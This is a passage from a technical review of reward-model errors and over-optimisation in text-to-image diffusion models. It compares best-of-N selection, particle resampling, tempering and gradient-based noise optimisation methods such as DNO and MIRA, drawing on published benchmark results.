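| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

CLIP was the most accurate model on this test and HPSv3 the least, the reverse of their ranks on the HPDv3 test. CLIP's success shows that the captions weren't too hard for a small network to match. But the published figures imply that the deliberately unattractive image was the right answer in nearly every pair. The test therefore detects only errors in favour of attractive images, and a scorer that always chose the unattractive one would have done very well.

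Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test on emotions. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, trying to leave everything else unchanged. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time. It was right 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, an image-text matching network with no preference training, was right 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness.

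The penalty also appears on real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs that deliberately used blur, grain or unusual exposure, and generated a clean image of the same subject for each one. Although the prompt asked for the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. Part of this gap could come from HPSv3 favoring the look of generated images in general.

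About 10,000 paintings, many of them abstract, averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than the output of most recent image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The comparison is rough because the paintings and the generators had different prompts. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the low scores are unlikely to be due to content that was too hard to recognise.

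Whether these low scores are errors depends on the true reward. Guo and colleagues accept that the scorers predict what most people like, as their developers intended. A low score for a grainy, badly lit photograph may be correct if the true reward is average taste, but it is wrong if the true reward is how well the image matches what the user asked for. In that case, stronger optimisation will take the image further from the request.

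The way Ma and colleagues prepared HPSv3's training data probably contributes to the problem. Annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs to take part. Training used only pairs on which the annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence, apart from the choices of Midjourney users. This removes careless answers, but also the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

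## Image experiments that choose among samples

An audit can show which images a reward model overrates, but not how often selection will pick such images from a generator's samples. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested selection directly in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, using three search methods and several scorers, which they call verifiers. They treat generation as a search for good starting noise.

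### Lost variety on ImageNet

The first experiments used SiT-XL, a diffusion model that makes a picture of a category the user names. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Random search, another name for best-of-N, tried up to 256 starting noises and kept the one whose picture scored highest. The score measured how strongly a classifier assigned the picture to the requested category. One classifier used CLIP, and the other used DINO, a network that learns image features without labels.

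Ma and colleagues tracked four measures:

- **Inception Score** rises when a separate classifier recognises the pictures' categories with confidence.
- **Precision** is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones.
- **Recall** is the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones, so it falls when variety is lost.
- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) compares the average and spread of image features in the generated set with those of real photographs, and lower is better.

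As the search grew, Inception Score and precision kept rising while recall fell. FID also got worse past a certain amount of search. Ma and colleagues called this "verifier hacking".

The classifier scores each picture separately, so a thousand copies of one perfect husky picture would get a higher average score than a thousand different good ones. Choosing the highest-scoring pictures can therefore reduce variety quickly. Suppose that some feature of husky photographs follows a standard normal distribution, that the base model reproduces it exactly, and that the classifier is most confident when the feature is 0. Keeping the best of 4 pictures reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.35, and keeping the best of 16 reduces it to 0.10. For a single normal feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so it rises from 0 to 0.43 and then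 to 0.81, even though the chosen pictures are more typical of huskies than random ones would be.

Verifier hacking in this sense can happen even when the classifier is right about each picture, because the reward doesn't measure variety across the set. The loss of variety matters a lot to someone generating a training set, though it may not matter to someone who wants a single picture of a husky.

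Ma and colleagues also tried a score that depends on the whole set of pictures. They kept a running average and covariance of the features of the pictures chosen so far, and added whichever candidates brought these closest to the values for real photographs. FID then improved substantially with more search. Because this method selects pictures by the same measure used to evaluate them, they present it only as a proof of concept, but they suggest scoring whole sets as a more fundamental remedy.

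### Searching close to the starting noise

The other two search methods make small changes to a sample instead of drawing new ones. Zero-order search is the noise search described earlier, with each new noise at a fixed distance from the current one. Search over paths works on partly denoised pictures:

1. Draw a few starting noises and denoise each to a chosen noise level.
2. Make several copies of each result and add different fresh noise to each copy.
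3. Denoise the copies to slightly below the level they started from, predict the finished pictures and score the predictions.
4. Keep the best few and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left, then choose the best finished picture.

With both methods, FID worsened more slowly while Inception Score kept rising. Ma and colleagues attribute this to locality, meaning that each picture's search starts from its own random noise and stays nearby, so pictures of the same category keep some of their original differences. The effect of step size in zero-order search supports this explanation. With large steps, the search reached its highest Inception Score, but FID began to worsen after about 1,000 network evaluations, or roughly 20 candidate pictures.

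Local search also optimises the reward less, which could explain part of its benefit. In the text-to-image tests below, it scored slightly lower than random search on every reward it was maximising. A fair test would compare the methods at the same score, because random search also loses less variety when it has fewer candidates.

### Choosing among FLUX.1 images

For text prompts, Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev and DrawBench, a set of 200 varied and often difficult prompts. The search budget allowed 96 candidates per prompt. They selected images using the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore, ImageReward or an ensemble of all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, then graded each chosen image from 0 to 100.

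| Random search by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by aesthetic score raised that score and lowered CLIPScore, and choosing by CLIPScore did the reverse. Ma and colleagues see this as verifier hacking too. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and scores stylised pictures higher, while CLIPScore gives more weight to the match with the text than to visual quality. But the losses were only 2% to 3% of the starting values, and the grader rated the selected images higher in both cases. With 96 candidates, selection caused a trade-off between the two qualities without an overall decline.

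That conclusion depends on the grader, which is itself a model with its own biases. It scored accuracy, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance. When Ma and colleagues searched with the ensemble over 64 rounds, originality rose from 67.6 to 75.4, emotional resonance from 74.0 to 79.3, accuracy from 89.4 to 93.8 and visual quality from 93.0 to 93.6, while consistency did not rise. Almost three quarters of the total gain therefore came from originality and emotional resonance, the two most subjective scores. Before any search, the grader also scored PixArt-Σ, a smaller model, slightly higher overall than FLUX.1-dev (84.67 against 84.29), even though PixArt-Σ scored almost five points lower on accuracy. A person who mainly wants the requested picture might well prefer FLUX.1-dev.

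### The rank-averaged ensemble

The three scorers use different scales, so Ma and colleagues combined ranks instead of scores. Each scorer ranks the candidates for a prompt, and the candidate with the best average rank wins. An image ranked 1st for aesthetics, 60th by CLIPScore and 50th by ImageReward has an average rank of 37, and loses to one that all three rank 10th. This makes it hard for an image to win because of one scorer's error, unless the other scorers share it. Averaging ranks also discards the size of the differences between scores, so a serious fault counts no more than a slight one if both lower the image by the same number of places.

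The ensemble got the grader's highest score on DrawBench. It did less well on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether an image has the colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects that the prompt specifies. Ma and colleagues used 1,800 prompts, made two images for each, and searched over 64 candidates per image.

| Random search by | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Number | Complex |
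|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories. Choosing samples by aesthetic score gave worse results than no search in five of the six, so giving the aesthetic predictor equal weight in the ensemble lowered the ensemble's scores. ImageReward may have an advantage on colour, shape and texture, because it is built on BLIP and a BLIP model also scores those categories. But ImageReward also came first on positions and numbers, which are scored by an object detector.

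The best ensemble therefore depends on the task. Giving each member equal weight suits a user who cares about everything the members measure. If one member measures something irrelevant to the request, it is better to remove that member than to rely on the others to outweigh it.

### What staying within the base model's distribution guarantees

Fine-tuning on an aesthetic or CLIP reward can make a generator collapse and produce one kind of high-scoring image for every prompt. Ma and colleagues argue that choosing among samples avoids this because it leaves the network unchanged and the chosen images "remain within the learned data distribution".

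In random search, every selected image is an unmodified sample from the base model, which limits the harm that reward errors can do. As the analysis of best-of-N showed, choosing among N samples makes any kind of output at most N times as common, whereas fine-tuning has no such limit. With 96 candidates, a defect found in one image in 10,000 can appear in at most about 1% of the selected images.

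The limit gives little protection against defects that the base model often produces, such as a poor match for the prompt. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), three annotators judged 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the majority marked 58% as a poor match. The figure was 86% for prompts about the positions of objects and 99.6% for prompts that asked for written text.

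Kim and colleagues then used several scorers to select the best of 16, 64 and 256 images. The images chosen by BLIP-2, an image–text network without preference training, got worse as the number of candidates grew. ImageReward chose some images in which an object was only partly visible, and CLIP's choices from larger sets were sometimes less realistic. The evidence for these trends is example images, not measured rates, but the examples still show that a selected image can be bad without leaving the base model's distribution.

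The N-fold limit also doesn't apply to zero-order search or particle resampling. Both build new candidates from those selected earlier, so their enrichment can compound from round to round. Statisticians use particle resampling to simulate events far too rare to appear in the same number of independent draws. In Ma and colleagues' FLUX.1 tests, the local methods scored below random search, so they did not use this compounding effectively there.

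A set of images can also drift even when each image looks plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured this for CoDe, which keeps the most promising partly denoised candidates every few steps. They guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION predictor on 51 animal prompts. Going from 4 candidates to 40 raised the aesthetic score from 8% to 19% above the base model's. Over the same range, a CLIP-based distance from the base model's images rose from 1.36 to 1.92 times its value for unguided samples. CLIPScore stayed within 0.3% of the base value, so the images still matched their prompts. However, animal prompts are easy to match, and CLIPScore would not detect a loss of variety.

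### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, tested Feynman–Kac steering, the form of particle resampling described earlier, on four versions of Stable Diffusion. They used four particles, ImageReward as the reward and λ = 10, and resampled at five points in a 100-step run. At each point, a particle's weight depended on the highest predicted reward it had reached so far.

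This rule helps a particle that reaches the top of ImageReward's range early, whereas a rule based on improvement would penalise it because its score can't rise any further. However, this rule rewards the same early success at every resampling point, so copies of one particle can replace the others. Singhal and colleagues found that it gave the best match with the prompt but less varied particles.

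The table compares best-of-4 with steering. Both methods return the candidate with the highest ImageReward score. The two held-out scorers are HPS and GenEval. GenEval tests whether an image contains what the prompt asks for.

| Base model | ImageReward | HPS (held out) | GenEval (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.800 → 0.927 | 0.256 → 0.263 | 0.546 → 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.737 → 0.898 | 0.265 → 0.263 | 0.524 → 0.546 |
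| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.888 → 1.006 | 0.263 → 0.268 | 0.617 → 0.629 |
| SDXL | 1.236 → 1.298 | 0.296 → 0.302 | 0.635 → 0.649 |

Steering raised ImageReward in every case. The held-out scores mostly rose too, but only a little, and HPS fell slightly for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model with the largest ImageReward gain. Steering with four particles showed no sign of serious over-optimisation, and it was only slightly better than best-of-4.

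*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later compared both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, again with ImageReward as the reward, and found no benefit. The comparison also included the paper's own method, TRI-TSMC.

| Method | Samples in total | ImageReward | HPS (held out) | GenEval (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
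| No selection | 1 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.261 | 0.553 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 |
| TRI-TSMC | 8 | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 |

Steering trails best-of-N here on all three measures at both budgets. The two studies may have scored their results differently, since best-of-4 gets 0.599 on GenEval in one and 0.524 in the other with the same base model. Wang and colleagues also report the best score among the candidates for both ImageReward and HPS. If they chose the highest HPS separately, that would favour independent samples, which differ more from one another than copied particles do. The evidence that resampling beats plain selection on images is therefore weak, at least for small numbers of particles.

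Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, are more favourable to intervening early. They found that resampling and pruning both used computation more efficiently than best-of-N. Pruning drops weak particles without copying strong ones, which suits deterministic samplers, where copies of the same state would all become the same image. Their depth-first method follows one sample at a time and, if the sample's predicted score falls below a threshold, adds noise back and tries again from there. The search stops once the score is good enough, so an easy prompt gets little selection and a flawed scorer is less likely to do harm.

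### Tempering and DAS

Resampling can go wrong early in a run, when the predicted images are still blurry. At λ = 10, a particle gets 148 times the weight of another if its predicted image scores half a point higher. One particle that scores high by chance can therefore replace all the others before anything recognisable has formed.

Tempering reduces this risk by multiplying the reward by a factor γₜ that starts near 0 and rises to 1 by the end of the run. The same half-point lead is then worth a ratio of only 1.6 when γₜ = 0.1, and 12 when γₜ = 0.5. DAS (Diffusion Alignment as Sampling) combines tempering with gradient guidance, following the scheme that Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, set out:

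1. Start a group of particles from independent random noise.
2. Denoise each particle by one step, with a push along the gradient of the predicted reward.
3. Multiply its weight by exp(λ · [γₜ₋₁ · r(x̂₀(xₜ₋₁)) − γₜ · r(x̂₀(xₜ))]), the change in its tempered reward.
4. Correct for the push by multiplying the weight by the base model's probability density for that step and dividing by the guided sampler's.
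5. Resample the particles by weight, increase γₜ, and repeat from step 2 until the images are finished and γₜ = 1.

Tempering can reduce the sampler's own error, such as the early collapse onto one particle. It cannot prevent reward over-optimization if the reward model is wrong, although DAS was presented in 2025 as alignment "without reward over-optimization". The reward still applies at full strength at the end of the run, so with enough particles DAS samples from the ordinary reward-tilted distribution, including every image the reward model overrates.

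DAS nevertheless did well in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, where Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method. They optimised Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the LAION aesthetic score, held out ImageReward for evaluation, and measured variety by the perceptual distance between images.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Variety | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
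| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DRaFT (fine-tuning) | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DDPO (fine-tuning) | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

DAS and DRaFT reached the same aesthetic score, so this comparison avoids unequal optimisation. DAS kept all the variety and gained on the held-out scorer, while DRaFT lost heavily on both, even though Lee and colleagues used its last checkpoint before over-optimisation. This is better evidence that sampling is safer than fine-tuning than Ma and colleagues' argument. It doesn't isolate the effect of tempering, though, because DAS, unlike DRaFT, also leaves the network unchanged.

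ImageReward may also be a lenient check in this setting. Lee and colleagues' own method combines fine-tuning with search, and one version of it raised the aesthetic score to 9.18 out of 10. The held-out ImageReward score was 0.91, about the same as the base model's. Either those images were close to the best that LAION's raters ever saw, or ImageReward barely responds to the features that the aesthetic predictor overrates.

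### Parallel tempering

Oh and colleagues provide a closer test of tempering because they compared DAS with the twisted diffusion sampler (TDS), which follows the same steps with γₜ fixed at 1. They also tested their own method, PATHS, which uses tempering to choose the starting noise.

PATHS runs four chains, each of which repeatedly makes a small random change to a noise vector and accepts or rejects it. The chains divide the reward by temperatures of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The hotter chains pay less attention to the reward and can cross regions of low reward, while the coldest one settles on noises that score well. Every few steps, neighbouring chains may swap their noises. If the hotter chain has found the better noise, they always swap. Otherwise they swap with probability

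exp(−λ · (1/T_cold − 1/T_hot) · (r_cold − r_hot))

With λ = 10 and temperatures of 1 and 2, two chains swap their noises with probability 14% when the colder chain's reward is 0.4 higher. At the end, the noises in the coldest chain become the starting particles for an ordinary run with guidance and resampling.

The base model was FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. One task used 50 prompts that asked for objects at given positions. An object detector supplied the reward, and the held-out checks were ImageReward, VQAScore (which measures how well the image matches the text), and a second detector. Best-of-4 in this table means running four separate chains at the coldest temperature and keeping the one with the highest reward.

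| Method | Detector reward | Second detector | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.827 | 0.766 |
| DAS | 0.297 | 0.299 | 0.872 | 0.774 |
| Best-of-4 chains | 0.363 | 0.355 | 0.826 | 0.771 |
| PATHS | 0.376 | 0.366 | 0.949 | 0.797 |

DAS scored lower than TDS on the reward used for steering and slightly higher on the two general quality measures, as one would expect from gentler optimisation. But it also scored lower on the second detector, which measures the requested layout. The pattern reversed in a second task, which asked for exact numbers of objects. There, DAS made smaller counting errors than TDS (1.79 against 2.08) but had a lower ImageReward score (−0.33 against −0.24). These results don't support a general claim that tempering prevents over-optimisation.

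PATHS did best overall on every measure in both tasks, but the layout results look less consistent when split by difficulty. Compared with best-of-4 chains, it raised the detector reward on the 30 simple prompts from 0.428 to 0.450, but ImageReward fell from 0.856 to 0.820 and VQAScore from 0.893 to 0.858. On the 20 complex prompts, the detector reward hardly changed (0.265 to 0.266), yet ImageReward rose from 0.781 to 1.411. The 1.411 figure is doubtful because, combined with the score for simple prompts, it gives an overall average of 1.06, while the published average is 0.949. A score of about 1.14 on the complex prompts would match the published average.

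### Trust regions

TRI-TSMC, the method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, tempers the weights of whole samples. It first runs a few particles and weights each finished path by how much more often it should appear under the tilted distribution. It then looks for the distribution closest to that target within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler. The exact solution raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.25, for example, a ratio of 148 between two weights becomes 3.5. A small network learns to steer the sampler towards the reweighted paths, and the next round starts from the improved sampler.

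The KL limit restricts how far the sampler moves in each round, but not how far it ends up from the base model. The final target is still the full tilted distribution, so the limit does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. The image results fit this reading. With the same total number of samples, TRI-TSMC scored higher than best-of-8 on ImageReward, which it was optimising, but lower on both held-out measures, by almost seven percentage points on GenEval.

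### When people judged the selected images

All the results for selection methods so far come from automatic scorers, apart from Kim and colleagues' examples. For the paper that introduced ImageReward, Xu and colleagues asked people to compare images selected from 64 candidates with unselected images from the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also fine-tuned the model on each scorer. These are the results for prompts from real users:

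| Scorer | Best-of-64: ImageReward | Best-of-64: human win rate | Fine-tuned: ImageReward | Fine-tuned: human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.63 | 67.2% | 0.47 | 52.9% |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% | 0.46 | 56.9% |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% | 0.61 | 58.4% |

People clearly preferred the selected images, whichever scorer was used. Higher ImageReward scores went with higher win rates, but the relation was weak among the highest scores. Selecting with ImageReward instead of PickScore almost doubled the ImageReward score but added only about one percentage point to the win rate. On a second set of prompts, the same change raised the score from 0.76 to 1.41 and the win rate from 72.7% to 74.4%. Part of the extra score probably comes from ImageReward's own errors, because selecting by its score favours images that it overrates and people don't.

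The same table shows why a held-out score is more informative than the score a method optimised. The images selected by HPS and those from the model fine-tuned on ImageReward have nearly the same ImageReward score (0.63 and 0.61), but people preferred the HPS-selected images to the baseline 67% of the time and the fine-tuned model's images only 58% of the time. ImageReward was the fine-tuned model's training target but was not used to select the other images, so it was an independent check only for them.

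Xu and colleagues' comparison uses one value of N, so it can't show whether people's preference had already peaked at a smaller N. Kim and colleagues' annotations give some indication, because they include human labels for 50 images for each of 550 prompts. Kim and colleagues ranked the images by score and calculated average precision, which is high when the images near the top of the ranking match the prompt. If the scorers' worst mistakes were concentrated among the images they scored highest, precision would be lower for the top 5 than for the top 25. Precision was higher for the top 5 for all four standard scorers on all three groups of prompts. On a varied set of prompts, ImageReward's precision was 0.755 for the top 5 and 0.708 for the top 25. On prompts that combine two objects, PickScore's was 0.848 for the top 5 and 0.741 for the top 25.

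With up to 50 candidates, images with higher scores matched the prompt better on average. The match was still far from reliable on prompts that ask for a specific number of objects, where ImageReward's precision for the top 5 was only 0.611. The annotators judged the match first and considered image quality only where it affected the match, so their labels are little evidence of realism.

Kim and colleagues improved the ranking with TextNorm, which compares an image's score under the real prompt with its scores under similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" in place of "two dogs". An image that scores well under all of them gets a low final score. Applying TextNorm to ImageReward and PickScore together raised the top-5 precision for counting prompts to 0.877. Precision would probably be lower on new prompts, because the team tuned the method's settings on the same benchmark. However,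 people who compared the best-of-N images also favoured those chosen with TextNorm.

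## Image experiments that follow the reward's gradient

Gradient methods can reach much higher scores than selection. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, compared the two using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Unguided images averaged 5.37. Best-of-N selection reached 6.53 in ten minutes of computing per image, enough for about 300 draws. Direct noise optimisation, which adjusts the sampler's noise by gradient ascent, reached 7.20 in three minutes and 8.59 in its longest run.

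If the scores of random draws are normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.4, so 8.59 is about eight standard deviations above the average. Only about one random image in 10¹⁵ would score that high. No human comparisons support the scores of images that rare.

### Why a gradient finds flaws that random draws miss

The usual explanation comes from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, such as a faint pattern over a photograph, that a person doesn't notice but that makes a neural network give a very different output.

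Such changes are far easier to find with a gradient than by chance. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to these values, a small change of length ρ in the direction of g raises the score by about ρ‖g‖. A change of the same length in a random direction typically moves the score by ρ‖g‖ divided by the square root of 786,432, or about 1/890 as much. The best of 1,000 random changes raises the score by about 0.4% as much as the gradient step. The gradient step works better because it shifts every colour value slightly in whichever direction raises the score.

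Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, apply this explanation to reward models. They cite earlier work on classifier guidance, where gradients from ordinary classifiers lowered sample quality. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes reduced the problem.

The explanation is incomplete for noise optimisation. Invisible changes inflate the score without spoiling the picture, but users complain about visible damage. The optimiser also changes the noise rather than setting pixels directly, and a denoising network that produced only realistic pictures would block many adversarial patterns. Visible damage usually requires the generator to produce images outside its own distribution as well.

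### How noise optimisation leaves the base model's distribution

Tang and colleagues showed this first in two dimensions. Their base model generated points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2, and the reward rose towards a peak at (1.4, 1.4), well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every point had left the ring. The reward was correct by definition, so the error came from the generator, which had produced points that the base model would never make.

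In the second example, the prompt was "black duck" and the reward was the average brightness of the pixels. The duck looked blue after about 20 steps and white after 50.

Tang and colleagues attribute these failures to noise unlike any random draw, on which the denoising network can make large errors. For instance, all-zero noise produced an image with nothing recognisable in it, even though the Gaussian density is highest at zero. They distinguish this problem from shortcuts in the reward model, which give high scores to images that look almost the same as ordinary ones.

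With 50 denoising steps, direct noise optimisation adjusts over 800,000 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adjusting them all raises the reward faster than adjusting the starting noise alone.

### The penalty on atypical noise

To keep the noise realistic, Tang and colleagues test whether it has the statistics of a random draw. They cut the noise vector z into m blocks of k numbers each, usually with k = 2. In random noise, the average of the blocks is close to zero and their covariance matrix is close to the identity matrix. Let A be the length of the average block, and B the size of the difference between the covariance matrix and the identity. Standard inequalities limit the probability of deviations this large to

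p₁ = min(1, 2 · exp(−m · A² / (2k)))

p₂ = min(1, 2 · exp(−m · D² / 2)), with D = max(√(1 + B) − 1 − √(k/m), 0)

(The paper prints a maximum in place of each outer minimum, but a probability can't exceed 1.) The optimiser then maximises

r(x₀(z)) + γ · E[log p₁ + log p₂]

where x₀(z) is the finished image, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the expectation is over random reorderings of the numbers in z. Each gradient step uses 100 reorderings.

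Typical noise receives almost no penalty, because both bounds are usually 1. The test is sensitive to small systematic shifts. For example, adding 0.05 to each of the 16,384 numbers in one image latent gives A ≈ 0.07 and p₁ ≈ 0.00007, which lowers the objective by about 9.5γ.

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty on rewards that contradict the prompt, such as brightness for a black animal and darkness for a white one. Across 1,000 random seeds, the penalty slowed optimisation slightly, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, according to CLIPScore and a second image–text matching model.

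Tang and colleagues also optimised the LAION aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, using the other two as tests. The penalty improved the test scores, though its effect was smaller than with brightness. When the optimiser maximised the aesthetic score, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and had no significant effect on speed. They suggest that the penalty has less to correct here because the aesthetic predictor itself gives low scores to broken images.

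The test scores are not fully independent of the reward. All three scorers are built on CLIP, and HPSv2 and PickScore use the same version of it. A weakness in CLIP could therefore cause an image to score well on all three.

### MIRA

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that controlling the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a simple process in which each step multiplies the state by θ and adds noise of variance σ². After many steps, two starting points z₁ and z₂ give output distributions with a KL divergence of about

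(θ² − 1) · (z₁ − z₂)² / (2σ²)

when θ is above 1. If θ is large enough, even very close starting points lead to very different outputs.

This is an argument against limiting how far the noise moves. Tang and colleagues' penalty instead limits how unusual the noise's statistics become, and it has a different weakness. Because it averages over random reorderings, it does not depend on the order of the numbers. Sorting a random noise vector leaves the penalty unchanged, even though a random draw would almost never produce the sorted vector. An optimiser can therefore build highly unusual patterns without increasing the penalty.

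MIRA adds a penalty on the images instead. Its loss, which the optimiser minimises, is

−r(x₀) + β · KL(p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀))

where z₀ is the starting noise and z the optimised noise. Nobody can compute this KL divergence for an image model, so Zhai and colleagues replace it in four steps:

1. The divergence between two distributions of finished images is at most the divergence between the distributions of whole denoising paths.
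2. Each step of a path is Gaussian, so the log-probability of the path is a sum of terms −‖xₜ − μₜ‖² / (2σₜ²) plus constants, where μₜ is the predicted mean and σₜ² the variance.
3. The gradient of a Gaussian's log-density is −(xₜ − μₜ) / σₜ². Treating this gradient as the diffusion model's score function sₜ turns each term into −σₜ²‖sₜ‖² / 2.
4. Subtracting the sum for z₀ from the sum for z, and absorbing the factor of 1/2 into β, gives the penalty

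β · E[Σₜ σₜ² (‖s(xₜ | z₀)‖² − ‖s(xₜ | z)‖²)]

The published algorithm differs from this derivation. It computes the sum for z₀ once, before optimisation begins, so this sum is constant and does not affect the gradient. The remaining term rewards a large score function along the new path. A true KL divergence has its minimum, zero, when z equals z₀, but this penalty can become negative. Since the score function is a rescaled prediction of the noise, the penalty's main effect is probably to stop the predicted noise from shrinking.

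The experiments also optimise the noise at every step. Once all the noise is fixed, each z gives exactly one image, and the KL divergence between two different images is infinite. The derivation therefore doesn't justify MIRA in this setting, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### How much MIRA's win rates show

Zhai and colleagues tested MIRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SDXL-Turbo, with rewards that included the LAION aesthetic score, HPSv2, PickScore, brightness and darkness. They report win rates above 60% against strong baselines, with some exceptions. People preferred MIRA to direct noise optimisation in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 55.8% on SDXL. MIRA won 63.4% of comparisons against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo.

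The 80.3% result came from images optimised for the aesthetic score. The table gives automatic results for the same reward on 45 animal prompts. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, judged each method's images against unoptimised ones.

| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore (×100) | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | not reported | – |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 55.6% |
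| Direct noise optimisation | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42.2% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60.0% |

Direct noise optimisation had by far the highest aesthetic score and the worst results on the other two measures, as one would expect from over-optimisation. But its 42.2% win rate comes from 19 wins in 45 comparisons, too small a sample to show that its images were worse than unoptimised ones.

MIRA raised the aesthetic score by only 8% as much as direct noise optimisation did. It also scored lower than best-of-50, even though it took five minutes per image and best-of-50 took 1.6. Much of MIRA's advantage over direct noise optimisation may come from optimising less. Stopping direct noise optimisation early would also reduce the damage. In Tang and colleagues' tests, a one-minute run gave an aesthetic score of 5.75, close to MIRA's. Zhai and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal scores.

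The results for brightness and darkness are more convincing. MIRA achieved 87% and 84% of the gain from direct noise optimisation, and GPT-4o still preferred MIRA's images in 77.8% and 64.4% of comparisons. However, GPT-4o was instructed to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened and completely black or white images, which are typical faults of direct noise optimisation. The human participants were given no such list and chose the image they would rather receive, considering both the prompt and aesthetics.

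Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with several sampling methods at equal computing time. With the aesthetic reward, GPT-4o preferred MIRA to best-of-50 in 53.3% of comparisons and to DAS, the tempered particle method, in 37.8%. MIRA won at least 73% of the comparisons for brightness and darkness, where the desired images are rare and selection is inefficient.

### Optimising the text embedding

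Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, change the text input instead of the noise. Most text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance, which predicts the noise once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combines the two:

ε̂ = ε(empty) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty))

At a guidance scale of s = 5, the empty-prompt prediction has a weight of −4, so changing it has a strong effect on the image. The proposed method, Null-TTA, leaves the user's prompt alone and optimises the embedding of the empty prompt, which is the set of numbers that represents it inside the model. At each denoising step it maximises

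λ₁ · r(x̂₀) − λ₂ · wₜ · ‖ε̂′ − ε̂‖² − λ₂ · ‖φ′ − φ‖² / (2σ²)

where φ is the original embedding, φ′ the new one, and ε̂ and ε̂′ the noise predictions they give. The middle term is the KL divergence between the new and the ordinary denoising step, with wₜ a known weight, and the last term keeps the embedding near its starting point. The penalties weaken during the run, while the number of gradient updates per step grows, because predictions of the finished image become more reliable. After each update, the method also draws three candidates for the next state and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

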